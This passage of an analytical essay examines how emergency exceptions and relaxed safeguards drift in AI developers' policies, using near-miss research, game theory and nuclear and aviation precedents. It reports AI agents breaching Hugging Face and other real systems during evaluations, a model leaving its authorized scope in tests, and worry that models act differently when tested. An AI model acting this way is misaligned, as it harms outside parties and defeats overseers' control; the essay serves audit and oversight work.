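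The next experiments tested what people do after learning of a near miss. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data about failures, but only one group also got a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. One version was a computer exercise in which students made daily operating decisions and could look up estimates of wheel damage.

Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these participants were updating their beliefs sensibly, since a near miss is not a failure. They concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If that is correct, asking a manager to write down the risk on a request form may not help much, because the manager could enter the same 1% every time and still become more comfortable with it.

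Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) extended the work to natural disasters in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. People who had been through a near miss took fewer precautions against the next threat. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports the same effect in professional risk experts and the general public, so expertise does not reliably protect against it.

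The effect depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people made riskier decisions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect, according to an article by Dillon on PreventionWeb, a United Nations site about disaster risk. Visible damage seems to matter too. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told participants about earlier hurricanes and asked how they would respond to a new one. Those who had heard about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than those who had heard nothing or had heard about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. The harmless near miss made participants more optimistic but did not change their general appetite for risk. This is discouraging for emergency exceptions,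 because a mistake that an engineer quietly reverses leaves no visible damage.

The same small group of researchers did much of this work, although Kirshner (2021) studied the effect independently in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*. He attributes it to base-rate neglect, the habit of giving a particular case more weight than the general frequency of such cases. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, describes the evidence as unclear, citing some research in which farmers became more cautious after a near miss and some in which they became less cautious. Near misses probably make people bolder in many settings, but a company should not assume that everyone will react this way.

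### Rare events that people learn about from experience

Most uses of an emergency exception will be uneventful, without even a near miss. In the experiments reported in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues distinguished between people who read a description of a risk and people who had only their own experience to go on. They argued that people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

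*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) explains how such experiments usually work. Participants see two buttons on a screen, and each click draws a result from that button's hidden set of payoffs. In the most common version, participants click as often as they like without winning or losing anything, then make one choice that counts. Other participants read the payoffs and probabilities instead. One problem offers a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, since 10% of 32 is 3.2. Most people who read the description choose the certain loss, while most who learn by clicking choose the gamble.

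The gap appears across many studies. According to a meta-analysis that Hertwig and Wulff cite, it averages 18.7 percentage points when people choose between a risky option and a safe one. For events with a probability of 5% or less, the average is 13.3 points.

Some of this comes from chance in small samples. Someone who draws ten times from a gamble with a 10% chance of loss has a 35% chance of never seeing the loss. Critics have argued that this sampling error explains the result, and that people might be reasoning well from unrepresentative samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. The dispute matters for theories of choice, but less for a company using an exception. If an accident has a 1% chance per use, about four companies in five will have had no accidents after 24 uses,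 and their managers will be judging the risk from that record.

Results about small sums of money may not apply to blackouts. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* notes that researchers have mostly studied rare events and extreme outcomes separately. People might give more weight to a disaster than to losing 32 points, even if they have experienced neither. South Koreans' reaction to North Korean missile tests suggests that they don't always do so. Hertwig and Wulff describe a hotel in Seoul where guests carried on with breakfast after a launch. North Korea conducted 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020. Yet South Korea responded forcefully to COVID-19, probably because a badly handled outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015 had frightened people. The contrast is only anecdotal, but it fits the finding that experience makes people more careful when the harm was visible.

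### How much a safe record should count

A defender of the exception could reasonably object that survival is real evidence. If 24 uses have gone well, it would be irrational to be exactly as worried as before the first. This is correct, and the amount of reassurance can be calculated by asking how likely the record would be at different accident rates:

| Accident rate per use | Chance of 24 uses without an accident |
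|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

A clean record is about ten times as likely at a rate of 1% as at 10%, so someone who feared that the exception was very dangerous should be considerably less worried. But a clean record is only about 1.2 times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, so it hardly helps to tell those two rates apart. For an exception that could black out a city, the company probably cares most about that difference.

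The risk estimate also depends on what people knew beforehand. Suppose the company had estimated the risk at 1%, based on evidence equivalent to one accident in 100 earlier uses. Another 24 uses without an accident would lower the estimate to one in 124, or about 0.8%. That reduction is far too small to justify doubling the length of the exception.

Two safety researchers make a broader version of the objection. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an introduction from an online course, recounts Sidney Dekker's argument that departures from procedure may precede safe outcomes as often as they precede accidents. Erik Hollnagel thinks variation in how people work is normally a "drift to success", in which they gradually learn to handle uncertainty. Both are probably right about much everyday work, where people quickly see the results of their choices and procedures are often badly written. Their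 views apply less clearly to an emergency exception for a control network, where serious accidents are rare and people get little feedback before one happens.

Feynman's analysis of the shuttle's main engines is a good example of how to learn from a record. He counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 in the first half and three in the second. He credited the improvement to the engineers, who had studied the failures and apparently solved many of the problems. He then guessed that the next 250,000 seconds might bring at least one new surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the risk was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. This was more optimistic than the early record alone would justify, but still 200 times the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

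### Why work moves towards the boundary

Misreading a safe record makes people willing to approve the next exception, but someone also needs a reason to ask for it. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered an influential account of such reasons in 1997. *Rasmussen and practical drift* summarizes his model, in which an organization works within three boundaries. It goes out of business if it produces too little, its staff and equipment cannot cope if it demands too much work, and it has an accident if it takes too much risk.

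People try out different ways of working within this space. Managers look for ways to save money, which moves the work away from the economic boundary, and staff look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from the workload boundary. Both changes tend to bring the organization closer to the safety boundary, even if nobody wants more risk. Rasmussen called the result a "systemic migration of organizational behavior toward accident" and thought it happened under pressure to be cost-effective in a competitive environment.

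The safety boundary is also harder to see than the other two. A manager at the utilities' company sees the wage bill every month, and a duty engineer knows how unpleasant it is to approve actions at three in the morning. The exception lets the company keep fewer engineers on call and lets the engineers sleep. Neither the manager nor the engineer gets as clear a signal about safety. The safety boundary is fuzzy and can move when circumstances change, so the company may not know where it was until after an accident.

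Customers can add to the pressure. In 2012, the captain of the cruise ship Costa Concordia left the standard course to pass close to an Italian island and salute its inhabitants. The ship struck the island and 32 people died. According to a criminal suit described in *Rasmussen and practical drift*, the cruise line's directors had promoted such salutes as a marketing tool, and the island's mayor had thanked another captain for one, calling the practice an "indispensable tradition". A utility that gets used to an immediate response might similarly complain when the company goes back to asking its engineers first.

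Rasmussen's model describes the pressures on an organization but does not measure them, so it cannot predict how fast the organization will drift or whether it will reach the boundary at all. Accidents, regulators and alert staff can counteract the drift, and safety margins tend to widen for a while after a major accident. The model is most useful for explaining why good intentions may not be enough. A company that trains its managers to take near misses seriously will still face pressure to cut costs and reduce its engineers' workload.

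### Two developers and one exception

Competition can push a company to use an exception even when it fully understands the risk. Suppose two developers sell defensive AI, and each has an emergency exception that it could invoke when there is no real emergency. A developer that does this offers faster service and takes business worth 3 from its rival. But each such use also adds 2 in expected accident losses for each developer, because an accident at one company damages shared networks and the whole industry's reputation.

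If neither developer uses the exception loosely, both get 0. If only developer A does, A gets 3 − 2 = 1 and developer B gets −3 − 2 = −5. If both do, their gains and losses of business cancel out, but each loses 2 from its own expected accidents and 2 from the other's, so both get −4.

| | B refrains | B uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: 1 |
| A uses it | A: 1, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

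Developer A is better off by 1 if it uses the exception, whatever B does. If B refrains, A gets 1 by using the exception and 0 by refraining. If B uses it, A gets −4 by using it and −5 by refraining. The same is true of B, so both use it and get −4, although both would have got 0 if both had refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of sensible individual choices that leave everyone worse off.

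The numbers are invented, but the dilemma appears whenever the business a developer wins is worth more to it than its own share of the harm from the accidents it causes. If that share were 4 instead of 2, a developer would lose more by using the exception than it gained, and both would refrain. But if a run of quiet uses persuaded them that the share was only 2, both would use the exception and end up at −8. So underestimating the risk can create a race that an accurate estimate would have prevented.

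The outcome can change if the developers face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each avoids using the exception loosely until the other does, after which both use it loosely in every round. A developer that breaks first gains 1 now and loses 4 in every later round. If each round has a 20% chance of being followed by another, an average of 0.25 more rounds will follow, so the expected loss is also 1. If the chance is higher, each developer does better by holding back. The threat of retaliation fails if both know which round is the last, because neither can punish the other afterwards. It is also weak against a developer that expects to be so far ahead soon that its rival's reaction will not matter.

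The threat also depends on each developer being able to see what the other does. Suppose each round has a 50% chance of being followed by another, so a developer can expect one more round on average. A developer that breaks the understanding gains 1 but loses 4 if its rival notices, so the threat deters it only if the rival notices more than a quarter of the time. If there are no further rounds, visibility does not help, because a developer that sees its rival use the exception still does better by using it too. Visibility can even do harm if a developer mistakes its rival's real emergency for a loose use and retaliates. Some AI developers already have clauses about rivals in their safety policies, which makes it more important that they can tell what those rivals are doing.

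A shared rule with a penalty works even if the developers meet only once. Using the exception is always better by 1, so any penalty larger than 1 for each loose use makes refraining the better choice. Both developers should want such a rule, because it moves them from −4 to 0. But someone has to distinguish loose uses from real emergencies, or the penalty will also discourage the uses that the exception exists for. The rule also has to cover every serious competitor, because a third developer outside it can take business from the other two, who will soon ask for an exception to the rule.

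## Finding the exceptions already in use in AI

Lawmakers and companies write exceptions to AI restrictions into laws, safety policies and product announcements, under names such as derogation, waiver, marginal risk and trusted access. An auditor who searches only for the words "emergency exception" will not find much. Some of these provisions apply only when there is an urgent danger, while others relax a restriction every day for a chosen group of users, without anyone having to declare an emergency.

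### Laws and government policies

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to complete a conformity assessment, which checks a system against the Act's requirements, before anyone uses the system. Under Article 46, a national authority may allow a particular system to be used for a limited period while the provider finishes the assessment, if there are exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of important infrastructure. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, and the European Commission and other member states then have 15 days to object.

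In an urgent case, such as an imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities may start using the system without permission, as long as they request it during or soon after use. If the national authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the system's outputs, so an agency that invokes the provision carelessly may lose the work it did.

Article 46 has no track record yet because it matters only once the rules for high-risk systems apply. The EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, Article 46 may not cover defensive AI. The Act treats AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk, but its recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity. The utilities' company in the earlier example might therefore have no assessment for Article 46 to waive, and its own 72-hour provision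 might be the only relevant rule.

A White House budget office memo issued in April 2025, M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to follow minimum practices, such as testing before use, for AI that has a large effect on people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The second ground requires no urgent danger, so a busy agency could plausibly cite it in an ordinary week. The officer must track the waivers centrally and report them to the budget office. An auditor should ask for the age of each waiver as well as the total, since more than a third of NASA's waivers had gone ten years without review.

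The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive these reviews, but not the legal review, for urgent military need. The directive also exempts from the senior reviews some human-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The Pentagon knew in advance that such attacks would leave no time for deliberation, so it covered them in the ordinary rules and left the waiver for needs it did not foresee.

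### Developers' policies on rivals

AI developers publish policies on which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well.

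OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

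The last condition prevents two companies that both honour the clause from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, with OpenAI at 90, and a rival released a model at 60. OpenAI could drop to 61, but a rival bound by the same clause could not respond by dropping further, because it would have to stay above OpenAI. If a third developer were at 30, however, both companies could drop to 31, so the least careful developer could determine how far the others lower their safeguards.

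The condition about overall risk is weaker, because a rival's release has already raised the baseline. If ten releases in a row each added 5% to the existing risk, each company could call its own contribution small, yet the total would rise by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The clause also has no end date, and it doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves its own.

An auditor should read the clause alongside OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. This framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. An adjustment that complied with the first document could therefore still violate the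 second.

In February 2026, Anthropic instead removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic made this change openly, but an auditor can no longer count it as an exception when the company continues training without adequate safeguards, unless it has such a lead.

### Defenders who get fewer safeguards

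Hugging Face's staff could not use commercial models during the July 2026 attack because the providers could not tell them from attackers. OpenAI deals with this problem by vetting defenders in advance through its Trusted Access for Cyber program, introduced in February 2026. The program has automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership arrangement for organizations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer legitimate security requests.

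Later that month, OpenAI opened the program to vetted agencies at every level of US government (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* listed other intended users, including hospitals, school districts and water utilities.

In August, OpenAI set up two tiers under the name Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level guardrails that screen requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for advanced security work. OpenAI measured how often each version completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits:

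| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer guardrails made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself still refused them. So an auditor cannot tell how much changed just from reading that a company has "removed the guardrails". The test covers only advanced requests, and Blue may help much more with malware analysis, which is what Hugging Face needed.

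OpenAI controls access to Daybreak through conditions for joining: identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. Its August announcement does not require an emergency before a member uses the models, and it gives no date on which access ends. Daybreak is therefore a standing permission. A defender who has joined can use the models without asking for an exception, whether or not an attack is under way.

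It is hard to say how fast the program has grown. In April, OpenAI was expanding it to "thousands" of individuals. In November, OpenAI said that "thousands" of security professionals took part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Both statements could be true whether the number of participants stayed the same or quadrupled.

Growth in the kinds of access is clearer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI now lets companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco build the models into products and use them in work for customers. This could help the people who need it most, since a small water utility may not be able to run such a model itself. But TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* notes that it also shifts more of the risk of oversight onto the intermediaries.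 In April, OpenAI had said it might limit the use of its permissive models where it had little visibility into the user or purpose. An auditor should ask whether that still holds when users reach the models through a security company.

Anthropic offered its Mythos model to a smaller group through Project Glasswing, which Gold describes as a tightly controlled consortium, and argued that a slower approach was needed. OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, told Gold that the company did not think it should decide alone who gets access. Both positions are reasonable, but OpenAI's broader program will face more borderline applicants and more pressure from those it turns away or restricts. Some researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

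### Tests with the safeguards off

Developers routinely lift restrictions to test their own models. OpenAI evaluates dangerous capabilities using a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. This makes sense because an attacker might get around the refusals, and OpenAI wants to know the most the model could do. But the restrictions inside the model are then missing when testers ask it to do something dangerous, so the safety of the test depends on the environment around it.

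In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks without safeguards. That was a good reason to be relaxed about such tests, but it applied only to the models of the time, and OpenAI noted in the same document that it was deploying better models more often than ever. Each new model needed tests, so the exemption was used more often and with more capable systems, even if nobody loosened its terms.

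Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The harm was far below OpenAI's definition of severe, but the company's assumptions had failed. Its president, Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* also lists Meta among the developers that disclosed such incidents.

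Because the incidents affected three developers, one careless team is unlikely to explain them. In these incidents, as in NASA's experience with the O-rings, people accepted the loss of one protection because they believed in another. A useful record for an auditor would list every test that lifted a restriction, the protection that was supposed to replace it, and the date when someone last checked that protection against the current model. The date matters because an approval from 2025 would be weak evidence that the protection works for a model from 2026.

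### A disputed answer about missiles

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over what the US military could do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Washington Post reported two accounts of one exchange. According to a defence official, the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official described Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's reply as an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called. Anthropic called this account false and said it had already agreed to allow Claude's use in missile defence.

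The dispute matters because the two accounts describe different rules. In the official's account, Anthropic had an unwritten emergency exception, which the military would have had to negotiate by phone with a missile perhaps half an hour away. In Anthropic's, missile defence was an ordinary permitted use, so it needed no exception. A written provision would have shown which account was correct.

The wider conflict was about more than emergencies. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. Even a well-written exception will not satisfy a customer that wants no restrictions at all. The danger is that the developer agrees to an exception so broad that it effectively removes the restrictions.

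### Four mechanisms

A company can write an exception and use it sensibly for decades, so these provisions alone do not prove drift. Barkett and colleagues argue that the conditions for drift exist at AI developers. They identify four mechanisms in earlier disasters and look for each one in AI.

The first is production pressure, and there is good evidence of it in AI. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says pausing its training hurt it competitively. OpenAI's clause on rivals also makes a competitor's behaviour an explicit reason to reconsider safeguards.

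The second is false assurance from prior success, which Barkett and colleagues see in developers' reliance on benchmark results and uneventful releases. This probably describes the period before July 2026 better than the months after it, because a company that publicly admits it underestimated its models is no longer relying on past success, at least for the moment.

Barkett and colleagues use Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's divisions keep information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. A team may find and document a problem but have no power over the release. Outsiders can rarely check how well information travels inside a developer. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether a team still existed at all. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assessed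 catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team remained.

The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees acting for the US aviation regulator did much of the safety analysis of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. The software that repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down had started as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing expanded the software's authority in steps and judged each step acceptable. Barkett and colleagues see a similar arrangement in AI, where developers define, carry out and enforce most of the evaluations that are supposed to constrain them.

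Their argument shares a weakness with the shuttle studies because it also starts from disasters. They chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented those failures thoroughly. They acknowledge this limit and describe their contribution as mainly conceptual. They also admit that AI developers are more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were, but they doubt that awareness is enough if the organization stays the same.

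### Applying the test to dated changes

To tell learning from normalization, Barkett and colleagues ask whether policy revisions follow new safety information or competitors' moves. They suggest doing this across many revisions and looking at the content as well. Learning should make thresholds clearer or stronger, while normalization should make procedures more permissive and entrench clauses about competition. Six changes from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results:

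| Date | Change | Effect on restrictions | What it responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI adopts its clause on rivals | Allows looser safeguards | Possible releases by competitors |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Looser | Competitors' progress |
| August 2026 | OpenAI creates the two Daybreak tiers | Looser for vetted defenders | Refusals and the threat from attackers |
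| August 2026 | OpenAI starts rewriting its Preparedness Framework | Stricter | The Hugging Face breach and tests of Astra, a new model |
| October 2026 | OpenAI reorganizes its Model Spec | Unclear | Scrutiny after the breach, and possibly Anthropic's example |
| November 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers | Wider access with more controls | Demand from defenders, and new test results |

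The first two changes look most like normalization, because both make a company's safeguards depend on what its competitors do, and neither was based on a finding that the models were safer than expected. In the August rewrite, OpenAI responded to new information about its models with closer monitoring and tougher safeguards, which looks most like learning.

The Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, shows how the test can fail. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the October revision followed scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack and echoed Anthropic's approach, so an auditor could classify the revision either way.

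This problem will be common because AI companies release models so often. Suppose that notable moves by competitors occur at random, on average once every two weeks. The chance of at least one in the 30 days before any given revision is then about 88% (1 − e^(−30/14)). Most revisions would therefore come soon after a competitor's move, even if the move had nothing to do with them. It would be better to ask whether the content of a change fits the event. For example, a rule that limits internet access during training fits an incident in which agents attacked an outside company, but it would be a strange response to a rival's product launch.

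Whether a rule becomes looser or stricter is not a reliable guide either, because a company that loosens a restriction may be learning. Campbell and colleagues' findings on refusals, for example, gave developers a safety reason to loosen one.

The test also has no place for attackers, who are neither competitors nor a source of information about how safe a model is. OpenAI relies heavily on the threat from attackers to justify wider access. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which OpenAI published in October, describes a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. This is a reasonable argument for acting quickly, but the access tiers have no end date, even though the window is temporary. Once attackers do have such capabilities, defenders will presumably argue that they need the models even more.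 An auditor should ask OpenAI what would have to happen for it to narrow access again. If nothing would lead it to do so, OpenAI is using urgency to argue for a permanent change.

### Pauses and a shelved release

The strongest evidence against drift is that, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that if their work did not yet meet the new requirements, staff would have to wait "as long as it takes to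 get there".

Unlike Mulloy's launch constraint, which he waived for every flight, OpenAI's requirement held up work for at least a while, at some cost to the company.

At the end of September, OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models after more incidents with its agents. It resumed in October with stronger protections and no internet access for the models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. A developer that was getting used to such behaviour would probably have released the model with a warning.

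The need for a second pause is less encouraging because it means the controls OpenAI added in August did not prevent further incidents. The company may have found new problems because it was monitoring more closely, or it may have restarted too soon. Either way, the decision to stop again is evidence of learning, but restarting too soon would also suggest pressure to resume.

Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, even though it had dropped its pledge to pause. According to InfoCom, the company told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any safety incidents. Anthropic could still pause when it chose to, but without a written commitment, outsiders had no rule for judging whether six weeks was enough or whether it should have paused earlier.

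These pauses came soon after alarming events, when almost any organization becomes more careful. NASA also stopped flying shuttles after Challenger, and 17 years later it lost Columbia. A better test is whether the new controls are still in place after a year without an incident, when some managers will surely ask for exceptions to save computing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing overhead. If that means work that once took 100 units of computing now takes 120, a manager who got an exception from monitoring would save a sixth of the total.

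OpenAI has since made its controls more permanent. On 9 November it announced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published later that month, sets out measures for each stage, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release. Permanent systems are harder to abandon quietly than a temporary pause, but someone still has to decide who may override them.

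On 1 December, OpenAI proposed shared standards that would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed a defined level of capability. It argued that this would protect careful companies from a competitive disadvantage, and noted that it had paused its own training without knowing whether others applied comparable standards. This matches the earlier two-developer game, where both sides gain from a common rule. But OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits. The limits could also rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. Because that confidence can come from better evidence or merely from a long run without accidents, a shared standard would need to specify which one counts.

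### Planned expansion or repeated waiver

A company can keep a rule but repeatedly grant exceptions to it, or it can plan an expansion, announcing in advance that it will change who the rule applies to and on what conditions. Both can leave the same number of people with fewer safeguards, but only repeated exceptions resemble the history of the O-rings.

OpenAI's defender program is mostly a planned expansion. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026), OpenAI stated that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly, but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Consistent with that statement, it followed in September with *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment to subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

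A plan can still drift if the company stops enforcing its conditions. The most important step to check is the release of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. In August, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber was High but not Critical, and Axios contrasted it with Astra, whose release OpenAI had just delayed. Three months later, OpenAI gave select Daybreak Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, and said that all approved Red customers would get it within weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. This was only one step beyond the previous release, but a large change from the limited partnerships of February.

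In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical. If a model did reach that level, the framework called for a halt to development until the company had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI was still rewriting the document in August 2026, when it disclosed that Astra might have reached Critical. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company formally gave the model that rating and said it required stronger safeguards. An auditor should also establish when OpenAI specified those safeguards and which work continued until then. The company stopped many Astra-related workloads in August, so the answer may be reassuring.

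OpenAI also added controls with GPT-6 Cyber. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists monitoring specific to cyber tasks, checks that the model's behaviour matches the user's authorization, and limits on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure. In OpenAI's tests without deployment safety instructions, the new model acted outside its permitted bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The model's score on a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities rose from 32.1% to 48.5%.

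If these figures are right, the safeguards improved at least as much as the capability, as the April plan required. But the figures are OpenAI's own, and The Insider reported that the company worries a model might recognize a test and behave differently. Even at 0.07%, 700 of every million runs would go out of bounds, and thousands of customers in security work could quickly reach a million runs by each making a few a day.

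Small failures to apply the conditions would be an earlier sign of drift than another large release. For example, OpenAI required every individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key from 1 September. An auditor could ask how many accounts still had access without one on 2 September, who allowed it, and whether those accounts have keys now.

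## Writing the trigger so that only emergencies qualify

Members of OpenAI's Daybreak program do not need an emergency to use models with fewer safeguards. US nuclear plants once had the opposite problem, because until 1983 they could not depart from their licences even during an accident. The clause that changed this and a similar one for pilots are useful examples for an AI company, because both had to cover emergencies that nobody could describe in detail beforehand.

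### The nuclear clause

A nuclear plant's licence comes with technical specifications, which set operating limits and the steps staff must take when safety equipment fails. Regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets the plant take "reasonable action" that departs from these requirements in an emergency, but only under certain conditions.

The plant must need the action immediately. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1982) proposed the clause, it explained that plants should not use the clause when they have time to request a licence change. Even a very serious problem therefore does not qualify if there is time to make that request.

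According to the NRC's guidelines on event reports, the action must also protect public health and safety, which includes the safety of the plant's staff. An action that protects only the company's income does not qualify.

Finally, the exception applies only when no permitted action that would give "adequate or equivalent protection" is "immediately apparent". If a permitted action is good enough, the staff must take it, even if a forbidden one would be quicker. Because the test is what is "immediately apparent", they don't have to search every manual while the accident gets worse, but someone who doesn't look very hard can also use the exception more easily.

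Paragraph (y) requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that the decision passes to more senior managers if they are available. The NRC doesn't have to agree. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a review group recommended requiring the agreement of senior NRC staff, but the NRC thought this would shift responsibility for safety away from the plant, possibly to officials who were not qualified to judge.

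The NRC promised to review each use of the clause carefully afterwards, and to penalize a plant only if its action was unreasonable in the circumstances. It had proposed the clause partly because plants were reluctant to break their licences even when safety required it, and a harsher standard might have kept them reluctant.

The plant must report every use by phone within an hour and later in writing. One hour is the shortest deadline for the non-emergency reports listed in the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*. A plant that has to shut down under its technical specifications has four hours to report it. The NRC proposed dropping six other reporting requirements but leaving this one unchanged.

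### The aviation clause

The pilots' clause, 14 CFR 91.3, is shorter. It allows a pilot in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action to deviate from any rule in the same part of the US federal regulations "to the extent required to meet that emergency" (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*).

Those last words are the main limit. A pilot with smoke in the cabin may leave an assigned altitude to land quickly, but may not use the smoke as an excuse to ignore an unrelated rule. Under *Emergency Procedures* (2015), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance, so the pilot is soon flying with permission again.

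Nobody has to approve the deviation beforehand, because the pilot is the final authority on operating the aircraft. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.21 In-flight emergency* shows that drone pilots have almost the same power even though they stay on the ground, so regulators don't seem to trust pilots with it only because a bad decision would endanger the pilots themselves.

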